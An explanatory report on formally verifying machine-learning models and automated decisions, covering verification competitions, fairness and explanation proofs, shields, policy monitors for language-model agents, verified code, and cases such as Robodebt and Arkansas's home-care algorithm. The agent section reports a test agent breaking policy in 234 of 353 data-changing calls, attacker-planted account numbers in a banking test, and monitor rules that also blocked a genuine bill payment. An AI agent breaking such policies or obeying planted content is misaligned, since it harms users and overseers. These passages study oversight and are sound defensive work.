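Eight of the 13 tools, including ACT and the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no such answers, although its developers had Claude write it over two months. A reviewer who receives only a "verified" result from such a tool therefore does not have a proof. The organisers' long-term goal is for tools to write out proofs that a separate program can check.

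None of the 30 problem sets concerns credit or benefits. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes a broader imbalance, with research concentrated on a narrow set of properties, above all local robustness. A robust model can still be bad, for example if it confidently misjudges a whole group of applicants.

### A higher income should never hurt

Monotonicity is often more useful to a reviewer than robustness, because she can state it without knowing who deserves a loan. The 2026 version of the competition's standard format is the first that can directly express a question comparing two runs of the same network, and the organisers included 50 monotonicity problems about the ACAS Xu networks. Four tools found a counterexample to every one. There may be good reasons for an aircraft adviser not to be monotone, but the result shows that training alone doesn't produce this property.

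Lenders usually build monotonicity into the model. Many use boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees, and the training software can reject any split that would move the score the wrong way. This is now the de facto standard in credit modelling, according to *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026). A lender with such a model can promise applicants that paying off debt will never lower their score. But a monotone score can still put some groups at a disadvantage, as *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) points out.

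Constraints during training also can't enforce every rule. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) used an SMT solver to check models that predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. The solver found that the models broke physical rules in ways that ordinary testing had missed. Constraints enforced the simple rules, with some loss of accuracy, but not rules that combine several conditions or depend on a threshold.

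### Fairness to individuals and to groups

Under the definition these tools use, a model is individually fair if any two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender, get the same decision. The query is the same as for the benefit program, except that two copies of a network replace the written rules. It is much harder to answer than a local robustness query because it has to cover every possible applicant, not just a small region around one.

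Fairify (Biswas and Rajan, 2023) divides the possible applicants into groups, removes the units that never switch on within a group, and passes the remaining network to an SMT solver. It returns either a proof of fairness or a pair of applicants whom the network treats differently. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) argues that such tools treat all counterexamples alike, so a reviewer can't tell a rare case from a systematic pattern. *FairQuant* (2024) addresses part of this problem by calculating the share of individuals for whom the network is provably fair.

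Some definitions also allow small differences in other features. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) gives this version:

for all x, x′: Φ(x, x′, ε) ∧ conf(f(x)) > κ → f(x) = f(x′)

Here f(x) is the decision about applicant x, and conf is the network's confidence in it. Φ means that the two applicants match, within a tolerance ε, in everything except the protected attributes. The confidence threshold κ is necessary because every useful model has a boundary between approval and refusal, and two nearly identical people can fall on opposite sides of it. A higher threshold excludes more borderline applicants from the guarantee, and a small bias matters most for them.

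*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) applied this approach to a network trained on the German Credit dataset. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the solver proved that the network was fair with respect to gender in about 10 seconds and with respect to age in about 11. The result covers almost everybody, because when there are only two possible decisions, the confidence in the chosen one is practically always above 0.5. But the network was right about only 71% of applicants. Since 70% of the people in the dataset are good risks, approving everyone would be nearly as accurate and would also meet this definition of fairness.

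The same question arises for networks that are fair by design. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) takes a network that Fairify has already proved fair for every input and trains it in a way meant to keep it fair. Ordinary training on law school data led to violations of individual fairness in more than 74% of the cases tested. One of the provably fair starting networks predicted incomes in census data with 75.5% accuracy. In the census data that such studies normally use, about three-quarters of people are in the lower income group, so always predicting that group would score about the same. A reviewer who sees a fairness proof should also check how much the model has learned.

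A network that never receives an applicant's gender passes the individual test automatically. It can still fail a test of group fairness, which compares approval rates between groups. Suppose every applicant has a debt of 0.2, so the network approves incomes from 0.75 to 0.9. If men's incomes are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and women's between 0.3 and 0.8, the network approves 30% of the men and 10% of the women.

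To prove anything about such rates, the analyst needs both the model and a description of the population. FairSquare, a tool from 2017, takes both as programs and proves whether the ratio between the two rates stays above a chosen limit. The result depends on how accurately the population is described, and applicants may change when the economy does. Group fairness also has less tool support. *NNV3* (2026), which describes a verification toolbox that covers individual fairness, lists group fairness as future work.

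### Explanations with a guarantee

A solver can also explain a single decision. Suppose the lender refuses a loan applicant who has an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.3, and so scores 0.6. A formal explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the refusal, whatever values the other features take. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the usual way to find one. The tool starts with all the features fixed at the applicant's values, lets one vary at a time, and uses a verifier to check whether the decision could now change. If it can't, the tool drops that feature from the explanation.

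When the tool lets her income vary, the highest possible score is 0.8, at an income of 0.7. That is too low to change the decision, so the tool drops income from the explanation. When it lets her debt vary as well, she could get the loan, so debt stays. The explanation is "your debt is 0.3", and the solver has proved that this network refuses a loan to anyone with that debt.

Heuristic explanations can mislead. Popular methods such as LIME fit a simple formula to the model's behaviour near an applicant. Near this applicant, the score is 2x − 2y, so income and debt appear equally important. By that formula, raising her income from 0.6 to 0.85 would bring her score to 1.1. But the second unit would switch on, so she would score 0.65 and the lender would refuse her again.

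A formal explanation doesn't tell her what to do, though. For that she needs a counterfactual: at her present income, a debt of 0.05 or less would have been enough. A decision can also have more than one formal explanation. The applicant whose income and risk score were each sufficient for a refusal has two, and which one she gets depends on the order in which the tool frees the features. Freeing features one by one guarantees that none of the remaining features is superfluous, but not that the set is the smallest possible.

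The guarantee often doesn't cover all values of the other features. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* defines it for changes up to a chosen size, because small changes are easier to verify. A guarantee over all values is too broad, because it also covers impossible people, such as an 18-year-old with 30 years in the same job. To make the guarantee hold for them, the explanation may have to list features that make no difference to any real applicant.

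Each feature requires at least one call to the verifier, so large inputs take a long time to process. *FAME* (2026) uses bounds instead of exact answers. Its explanations still guarantee the decision but may contain unnecessary features, and the method can calculate the maximum number of these. It produced the first such explanations for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, where exact methods take too long. Most credit models have far fewer inputs, so formal explanations may become practical for lending well before they do for driving.

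### No formula for "creditworthy"

A good model should have all the properties described so far, but a bad model can have them too. To prove that a credit model is right, the analyst would need a formula for who is creditworthy, and the lender could then use that formula instead of the model. Past data is only a partial substitute for such a formula, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

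An image is a long list of numbers, and nobody can write down which lists show a pedestrian. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that researchers usually make do with small regions around the training images. If a training image shows a pedestrian, they require every image that differs from it only slightly in each pixel to get the same label. A proof of this covers faint camera noise, but not a person in a wheelchair or the original pedestrian two steps further on, because those images differ in thousands of pixels by large amounts.

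A second learned model can stand in for the missing formula. Some of the competition's problems use a network that generates pictures of a road with a vehicle at a given distance. The verifier must determine whether another network estimates the distance correctly for every picture that the generator can produce within a certain range. The winner settled 20 of these 21 problems, proving 8 and finding counterexamples to 12. The proofs cover more meaningful variation than pixel noise, but they apply only to the kinds of picture that the generator produces, and nobody has verified the generator.

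Engineers can also specify how wrong a component may be instead of what it should recognise. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses "perception contracts". For each true position of a vehicle, a contract gives the set of positions that the camera system might report. Engineers can then prove that the controls keep the vehicle safe as long as the reports stay within that set. Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing. The proof about the controls is exact, but the camera system's reports aren't guaranteed to stay within the contract in weather that the data didn't include.

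Language models could help people write specifications. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that they suggest candidate requirements, which people then review using consistency checks and test results. A phrase such as "maintain a safe distance" has no exact meaning until someone specifies the speed, the weather and how much uncertainty to allow. Using language models in this way could save engineers a lot of work, but it would not give them a formula that defines "pedestrian".

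Reviewers can learn a lot without such a formula, as the questions about the simulated cars and the comparisons between taxpayers showed. They may disagree about who should get a loan and still agree that a higher income should not lead to a refusal.

### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a network produces its results. Knowing this may let an analyst prove things about the network with less computation.

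*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that had learned to pick the largest number in a list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, an analyst could prove the model's accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) lists. But if she finds that the model works by giving the largest number the most weight and copying it to the output, she can bound the errors in each of these two steps, mostly by comparing numbers in pairs. This proof is shorter, but it guarantees a lower accuracy than the model actually has. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that researchers can also use such bounds to grade explanations of how a model works, because a more faithful explanation leads to a tighter bound.

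The method has not yet worked on realistic models. An explanation always leaves out some small effects, and the proof must assume the worst case for each, so the errors add up. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out how to generate such proofs automatically with a crosscoder, a tool that describes activity in all of a network's layers with one set of features. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the bounds were informative for parts of single layers but vacuous for the whole model, like a guarantee that it is right at least 0% of the time.

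In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) verify the explanation itself. They look for circuits, which are parts of a network that can stand in for the whole. In the lender's network, the first unit alone gives the exact score for everyone whose income and debt add up to 1 or less. A verifier checks the network and the circuit together and proves that their outputs stay close for every input in a region. In tests on image networks, circuits that other methods had found by sampling stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the input. A reviewer who relied on such a circuit would misunderstand how the network works.

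Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied this kind of work to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Earlier research had found two components that both seemed to detect a repeated name. For all 60 sentences tested, Zhang and colleagues could certify that one component kept focusing on the same word under very small changes to the numbers that represent the words. They could certify this for the other component in only one sentence.

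By their calibration, changes of about this size are 3% to 7% of the change needed to replace a word, or part of one, with its nearest alternative, so the certified region around a sentence contains no other real sentence. Their results for the whole model also depend on an error term that they estimated by sampling and then multiplied by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 attempts, which is good evidence but not a proof.

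### Large language models

No one can yet verify a large language model in full. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that SMT solvers and bounding methods still work only for small networks, though it suggests that some individual properties may become provable for models with billions of parameters. The NNV3 toolbox does not yet handle attention, the core mechanism of these models, or the way they generate text one piece at a time. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead explores relating transformers to much simpler machines that existing theory can analyse.

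Systems such as FlashProve can handle very large models because they only prove which model produced one particular output. To verify that a model never misstates an applicant's right to appeal, a tool would have to cover every letter the model could write. Someone would also have to define "misstates" for any possible wording.

The sentence classifiers in the competition show the limits of current proofs about language. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units then uses them to decide, for example, whether the writer is asking if they are talking to a robot. The tools verify only the small network. They found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 claims, but each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

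A statistical guarantee is a more realistic goal. If an auditor checks 3,000 randomly chosen letters and finds no mistake about the right to appeal, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 letters contain one. Simple sampling requires many more letters when failures are much rarer than that. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) develops a method for rare failures that gives a guaranteed bound, where earlier methods gave only estimates. Any such bound applies only to the kinds of request the auditor sampled, so an agency that starts using the model for a new benefit would need a new bound.

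## Can a synthesised program replace or restrain a learned model?

Program synthesis can help because small programs can be verified, while most large learned models are too complex. It can produce a simple program that imitates and replaces a learned model, or one that blocks the model's forbidden actions. A language model can also write ordinary decision code with a proof, so that no learned model makes the decision.

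### Extracting a decision tree from a neural network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. It starts with a network that already performs a task well, such as playing a video game, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the network and record its action in every state it reaches.
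2. Train a decision tree on these examples.
3. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add these examples to the old ones, train a new tree and return to step 3.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

Step 3 is necessary because a small mistake can lead the tree into situations the network never reaches, and the tree would otherwise have no examples for them.

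VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake is costly. It picks each training example with a probability proportional to

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected reward after action a in state s, V(s) is the expected reward after the network's own choice, and the minimum is over all actions. In the Atari game Pong, when the ball is far away, the best action might have an expected reward of 10 and the worst 9.9, which gives a weight of 0.1. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the values might be 10 and 4, which gives a weight of 6, so VIPER samples that state 60 times as often when training the tree. VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score in Pong, while an older method without these weights needed 7,967.

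The tree is much easier to analyse than a network. For each of five game states, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the inputs could change before the tree would choose a different action, which took less than three seconds per state. For a neural policy, the early solver Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

Bastani and colleagues also extracted a decision tree with 31 nodes for a simplified version of Pong. It got the maximum score in tests, but the Z3 solver found a case in which it loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. They added a node that chooses a safer action there, and Z3 proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. The proof assumes the game's simple physics, with no friction and perfect bounces.

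A proof about the tree applies to the decisions being made only if the tree replaces the network. Bastani and colleagues report that the network did not have the flaw they found in the tree, and that they could not tell whether it had others. Suppose a lender extracts a tree from its credit model and proves that a higher income never hurts an applicant under the tree, but keeps using the model. The proof does not guarantee this for the decisions applicants receive, even if the tree and the model agreed on every past case.

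### How much accuracy a readable program loses

A program that a solver can verify may still be too large for a person to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can look up the rules behind any action of a deep VIPER tree, but cannot work through the tree unaided. In Pong, a fairly small tree achieved most of the performance. A VIPER tree with 31 nodes broke even with its opponent, one with 127 nodes won by 20 points, and one with 769 nodes won by the maximum of 21.

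Programs fall further short of the network on harder tasks. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and still earned 4% less reward than the network. Another method, PIRL, searches for programs in a small language designed for the task. Bastani and colleagues note that neural networks outperform PIRL's programs even at balancing a pole on a cart, which a VIPER tree with three nodes does perfectly. The loss in performance therefore depends on the form of the program as well as on the task.

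Later methods try to reduce the loss or improve readability. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes PROPEL, which alternates between improving a neural policy and converting it into a program. The 2024 work on editable policies converts trees into Python code that people can change. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) simplify a program step by step and keep a change only if a statistical test indicates that performance has not meaningfully worsened.

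It is less clear how readable the results are. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) prints this condition from a program that schedules jobs:

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

If it holds, the program gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. A reviewer can see that a high ST, which measures how much the operation times vary, makes this choice less likely. But she would have to do arithmetic to predict a particular decision. The paper leaves studies with human readers to future work.

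For decisions about people, replacing a learned model with a readable program may often lose little accuracy, because the inputs are already a short list of meaningful facts. The verified German Credit network described earlier was hardly more accurate than a rule that approves everyone. A car that drives by camera is a harder case. VIPER's Pong tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers, rather than the screen image. A similar tree for a car would need another learned model to find the pedestrians, and a proof about the tree would not cover that model's mistakes.

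### Shields

If replacing a learned model would reduce accuracy too much, the controller can keep it and restrict it with a shield, a program that checks each proposed action and blocks or corrects unsafe ones. Software can synthesise a shield from a safety specification and a model of the environment, without analysing the learned model.

Suppose a car must not cross a stop line. In each time step, it can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, which changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1. It then moves forward by as many metres as its new speed, which is at most 3. The car is now 5 metres from the line at a speed of 2:

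| Proposed action | New speed | New distance | If it then brakes as hard as possible | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 3 | 2 m | It stops 1 m past the line | blocks |
| Hold speed | 2 | 3 m | It stops 2 m before the line | allows |
| Brake | 1 | 4 m | It stops 4 m before the line | allows |

Accelerating would not take the car over the line immediately, but it would make crossing the line unavoidable. To find such states, the synthesis works backwards:

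W₀ = all states in which the car has not crossed the line

Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ from which at least one action is certain to lead to a state in Wₖ

The first round removes three states, including a speed of 2 right at the line, because even braking would take the car over the line. The second round removes a speed of 3 at 2 metres, because braking from there leads to a state that the first round removed. The third round changes nothing, so the calculation stops. The shield then allows an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in W, the set of remaining states.

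If the car starts in W, it will never cross the line, whatever action the learned model outputs, because every state in W has at least one allowed action and every allowed action keeps the car in W. This guarantee holds only if the model of the environment is accurate. On ice, braking might not slow the car by a full unit, so the car could slide over the line from a state that the shield classifies as safe. The shield must also receive the car's true position and speed, and every command to the brakes and engine must pass through it.

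Cano Córdoba developed shields that allow for delayed observations and tested several kinds in driving simulators. Where no action is completely safe, a probabilistic shield can limit the risk. His fairness shields apply the idea to a sequence of decisions about people. They keep the difference between groups within a limit over a fixed period by changing as few decisions as possible, or by making the changes that carry the smallest penalty. These shields can conflict with procedural regularity, because whether an applicant's refusal is changed may depend on who applied before her.

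A shield can log the state, the proposed action and the action it allowed. An investigator can use this log to find dangerous proposals that never led to an accident. If the log showed that a car's model repeatedly proposed accelerating towards red lights, the maker would find it hard to argue that nobody could have known of the problem. But a log with no blocked actions does not show that the model is safe, because the model may not have met a difficult situation yet and the shield checks only what its specification covers. The shield also assumes the worst case, so a blocked action might have been harmless.

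### Checking what language-model agents do

Agents based on language models act by calling tools, such as a function that cancels a booking. A separate program can check every call against a written policy before the call runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of an agent that transfers money. If the recipient is not a verified family member, the agent pauses and asks the user to confirm.

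Sometimes the tool call alone does not show whether an action is allowed. An email may be harmless unless it contains secret data and an untrusted document influenced it. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, therefore record which events may have influenced each action, and write policies as logical rules over these records. A benefits agency could adapt one of their rules like this:

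`Deny(a) :- EndsBenefit(a), not HasApproval(a).`

The monitor blocks any action that ends somebody's benefit without approval. This guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every action, the recorded facts are correct and the rules express what the agency wants.

Language models can translate a policy into rules, but their drafts are often faulty. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, found structural defects in 37% of the draft rules for an airline's customer service policy. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that also blocked the two tools that authenticate users, so no conversation could start. Their compiler uses simple checks to repair or reject such rules.

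Without the resulting rules, a test agent made 353 calls that changed data, and 234 of them broke the policy. With the rules, 3 of 116 did. The number of permitted calls hardly changed (119 and 113), and the agent completed its tasks more reliably. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that blocking actions can help an agent succeed because a forbidden change to a database may make the task impossible to complete. But the number of violations depends on how one interprets the policy. Under a more permissive reading of its clause on user confirmation, the violation rate without the rules was 37% instead of 66%.

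The rules can also block legitimate work. In a banking test, the same method stopped every payment to an attacker's account, but it also refused to pay a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill, where an attacker could have put a false one. In a test without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell from 79% to 71%, although with only 16 tasks this could be chance. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports a better result for 16 airline rules, which let no violating change through in 100 conversations and blocked none of 49 correct changes.

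A person could decide about the bill. In the system that *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) tests, each check returns "allow", "deny" or "require approval", and the audit record contains the call's input, every rule's result and the policy version. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) sends cases for review to a queue that has an accountable person, and keeps a tamper-evident log from which an auditor can replay decisions under the policy in force at the time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found approval steps in 15 commercial agent systems, most of which cover single commands or calls.

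An approval step does not guarantee that a human reviews the action. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that pauses before sensitive actions, but operators can configure it to approve them automatically.

A check on each call can also come too late, when earlier actions have already left the agent with no permitted way to finish. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, therefore have the agent write a plan first and verify it with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In one example, the plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. The policy also requires the agent to check that the customer has not flown any part of the trip:

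for every cancellation c, there is an earlier check c′ of the same reservation that found no flight taken

The plan omits this check, so the verifier rejects it before the agent acts. During execution, a monitor still checks each call in case the agent departs from its plan. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can use the plan to find one that is permitted. On 207 tasks, the system never violated its specifications and completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best alternatives. The perfect compliance is unsurprising because the monitor enforces the same specifications that define a violation. He and colleagues checked these specifications by hand, clause by clause.

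Checking tool calls cannot enforce some policy clauses. The airline policy reprinted in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025), for example, forbids subjective recommendations, which an agent can make in a message to the customer without calling a tool.

### Programs that come with a proof

A language model can also write an ordinary decision program. *AlgoVeri* (2026) lists the three parts of a verified program as the code, the specification and a proof that connects them. The proof used to be the hardest part for language models, but this has changed quickly.

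In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the code and specifications for 1,007 programming problems. The model proved all 1,325 resulting theorems, typically in about three minutes and for $1.20 each. It could not change the code or the theorems, and Lean checked every proof, so nobody has to trust the model for this step.

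Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tested agents on CLEVER, a benchmark whose tasks start from a description in English. They found that 80 of its 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, and the benchmark's authors accepted all these findings. On the entries without these faults, the best agent completed the whole task in up to 96% of cases, though this figure relies partly on the agents' own judgement that their specifications were valid.

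The other figures in the table come from *AxDafny* (2026), *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) and *VeriContest* (2026).

| Benchmark | The model receives | The model writes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | code and specification | missing proof steps | 92.7% (June 2026) |
| Vericoding | specification | code and proof | 82.2% in Dafny, 26.8% in Lean (September 2025) |
| VeriContest | code and specification | proof | 13.8% (May 2026); 100% with repeated attempts and feedback (October 2026) |
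| VeriContest | description in English | all three parts | 6.8% (May 2026) |
| CLEVER | description in English | all three parts | up to 96.2% of entries without faults (May 2026) |

The low VeriContest figures are for older models. All these problems are short exercises, and Serbanuta and colleagues say they do not yet know how well their result carries over to commercial code, which has no ready-made specification.

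### Reviewing the specification instead of the code

If a machine has checked the proof, a reviewer can read the specification instead of the code. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that reading the specification will be the only check that scales as people accept more AI-written code without reading it. A developer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that reviewing AI-written code takes three to four times as long as generating it.

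*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) tried the approach on an online banking program. People reviewed the specification but did not read the code line by line, and a proof established a conservation property, roughly that transfers neither create nor destroy money. The property held in every simulation run, but it would also hold for a program that sent the money to the wrong customer. When specifications grew beyond a few pages, the AI sometimes dropped sections without warning.

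A weak specification can make a proof almost worthless. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is zero or more, a program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

Vempaty and colleagues also reproduced an existing method for generating verified code. The verifier accepted 99.1% of its programs on one benchmark, but about 95% of the accepted programs did not state what the result should be. For those, the verifier had checked basic properties, such as that the program finishes, but not that it gives the right answer. Only 1.9% referred to a separately written specification. The rest were not necessarily wrong, because the method's instructions never asked for such statements, but a reviewer could learn very little from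 the label "verified". The team's own system requires programs to refer to a separately written specification, and still 11% to 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests.

People and provers find different mistakes in specifications. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports 14 errors in a set of 300 reference problems. Human review alone found nine, attempts to prove the programs correct alone found two, and both methods found the other three. For the nine that only people found, a prover had already proved a theorem about the wrong specification.

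Reading the specification instead of the code saves a reviewer the most work when the specification is much shorter. A complete specification of the benefit program would repeat its three rules, so she could just as easily read the program. She would save more time on the surrounding code, which reads forms and converts annual income to monthly income. That code might be thousands of lines long, but she could specify its purpose in a few sentences.

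Nobody has a specification of who is creditworthy, so a language model asked to write a verified program for approving loans would have to invent one. The proof would show that the program follows this invented specification, which a reviewer could at least read and dispute.

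## Would formal analysis have caught well-known failures of automated decisions?

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from small programs, simulated crashes and invented cases. Four well-known failures are a harder test. A different part of the process went wrong in each, and the benefit program can illustrate the differences:

| What is faulty | In the benefit program | Documented case |
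|---|---|---|
| The rule | The program correctly applies an income limit of 1,500, but the statute sets it at 1,800. | Robodebt, Australia |
| The code | The limit is 1,500, but the programmer typed 1,050. | Home care, Arkansas |
| The record | The applicant earns 1,000, but the system has stored 2,000. | Post Office Horizon, UK |
| The prediction | A learned model flags an honest applicant as a likely fraudster. | Childcare benefits, Netherlands |

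Courts and official inquiries have established most of the facts about these failures. Whether formal analysis could have helped is a matter of judgement, because none of the agencies is known to have tried it.

### Robodebt: an unlawful rule

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Under Robodebt, a scheme that began in 2015, the government compared benefit records with annual income figures from the tax office. If people did not supply details of their earnings, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights. If the result suggested an overpayment, the system raised a debt.

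Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 false debts raised against 526,000 people under Australia's Robodebt scheme. A settlement in 2025 brought the total cost to A$2.4 billion. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that averaged income alone cannot establish a debt. The Royal Commission later found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024).

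A simplified benefit shows the problem. Suppose it pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. For an income of y, the entitlement is

b(y) = max(0, 500 − 0.5·max(0, y − 100))

A student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. In the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing and correctly receives $500 in each. Her annual income is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight, which would entitle her to only $50 a fortnight. The system therefore calculates a debt of 13 × $450 = $5,850. Peter Whiteford, an expert for the inquiry, explained on Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

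An analyst could have asked whether the facts on file prove a debt. Write yⱼ for her income in fortnight j and pⱼ for the benefit paid. The query looks for incomes that match the annual figure and make every payment correct:

y₁ + … + y₂₆ = 26,000 ∧ every yⱼ ≥ 0 ∧ pⱼ = b(yⱼ) in every fortnight she claimed

The solver would return *sat*, so the annual figure is consistent with no debt. The court said nearly the same thing in legal terms.

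An annual figure can sometimes prove that a debt exists. If she had received $500 in each of the 26 fortnights, she must have earned more than $100 in at least one of them. But a solver would find that the smallest possible overpayment is $500, compared with the $11,700 that averaging would give, because she could have earned nearly all the money in a single fortnight.

Testers could have missed the fault by trying only steady incomes. For people who claim all year and always earn between $100 and $1,100 a fortnight, averaging gives exactly the right total, because the benefit falls in a straight line over that range.

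The departments' lawyers or the Ombudsman could have asked these questions before the scheme started, using only the income rules in the Act and a short description of the averaging. They would hardly have needed a solver, since anyone with a spreadsheet could have constructed the student's case. Checking the source code against the designers' instructions would have found nothing wrong. Carney notes that the departments already held data contradicting the assumption of steady incomes.

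Before Robodebt, officials rarely averaged incomes and usually did so with the recipient's agreement, according to the inquiry's finding cited in the lawyers' magazine LSJ. Robodebt also made recipients disprove the debts. Someone who no longer had her payslips would still have needed a lawyer or a tribunal to insist that the government prove its claim.

### Arkansas: faulty code

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care elderly and disabled people received under Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The state then replaced the nurses' judgement with an algorithm. Almost half the recipients lost hours, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Elder v. Gillespie* (8th Cir. 2022). Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old with advanced dementia and a feeding tube, went from 46 hours a week to 35.

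The algorithm sorts people into categories using about 60 items from a questionnaire. Lecher (2018), in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, reports two problems with the software. The vendor had miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, and had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. The vendor's president admitted that the cerebral palsy coding was an error. The algorithm's designer, Brant Fries, denied that leaving out diabetes was an error, although he estimated that it had hurt about 19% of recipients.

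The error first came to light in court, when Jacobs's lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked Fries whether he could sort a person into a category by hand. Fries tried it with Jacobs's answers. The software had put her in a less severe category than it should have (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts*, 2016).

The state or the vendor could have compared the program with Fries's algorithm before launch. Write a for a complete set of answers:

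vendor(a) ≠ reference(a)

The algorithm fits on about 20 pages and works like a flowchart, so a solver could probably have handled it easily. The solver would have returned an example of a person with cerebral palsy whom the program put in the wrong category. The state would have needed the vendor's code and an exact version of the algorithm to compare it with, and could have required both in the contract. Concolic execution could also have produced test cases for Fries to check by hand. In court, he found a fault with the first case he checked, so a few hand-worked examples might have been enough to find it.

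The same comparison would have caught the diabetes problem only if the reference version included diabetes. If the analyst had used the version without diabetes, which New York also uses, the solver would have found no difference. Someone at the state agency had to decide which version Arkansas wanted.

A solver could also have settled a dispute about the algorithm itself. De Liban said that people who contracted pneumonia could receive fewer hours of care, because the flowchart would move them to another category. Fries denied this. An analyst could have used the solver to search for two sets of answers that differ only in pneumonia, where the person with pneumonia gets fewer hours.

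Formal analysis would not have prevented much of what went wrong. It could not have corrected an assessor's record that an amputee had no foot problems. The state also chose how many hours each category received, and a correct program would still have applied those limits. *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report* (Richardson, Schultz and Southerland, 2019) reports that most recipients could now get at most five hours a day, down from an earlier maximum of eight.

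The state could have estimated the effect by running the program on existing assessments and comparing the results with the hours people were receiving. De Liban found during the case that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

The courts decided the cases mainly on other grounds. The federal judge ruled that the state had not given Jacobs a proper explanation of the cut, but rejected her claim that the program lacked ascertainable standards. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information* explains that a state court barred the algorithm in May 2018 because the state had not given proper notice when adopting it. The state then introduced a different assessment tool. Richardson and colleagues report that about 30% of the people on the program were found ineligible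 at their latest assessment, although the eligibility criteria had not changed.

### Horizon: a faulty record

The UK Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system now run by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of subpostmasters (SCL, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, 2025). In December 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

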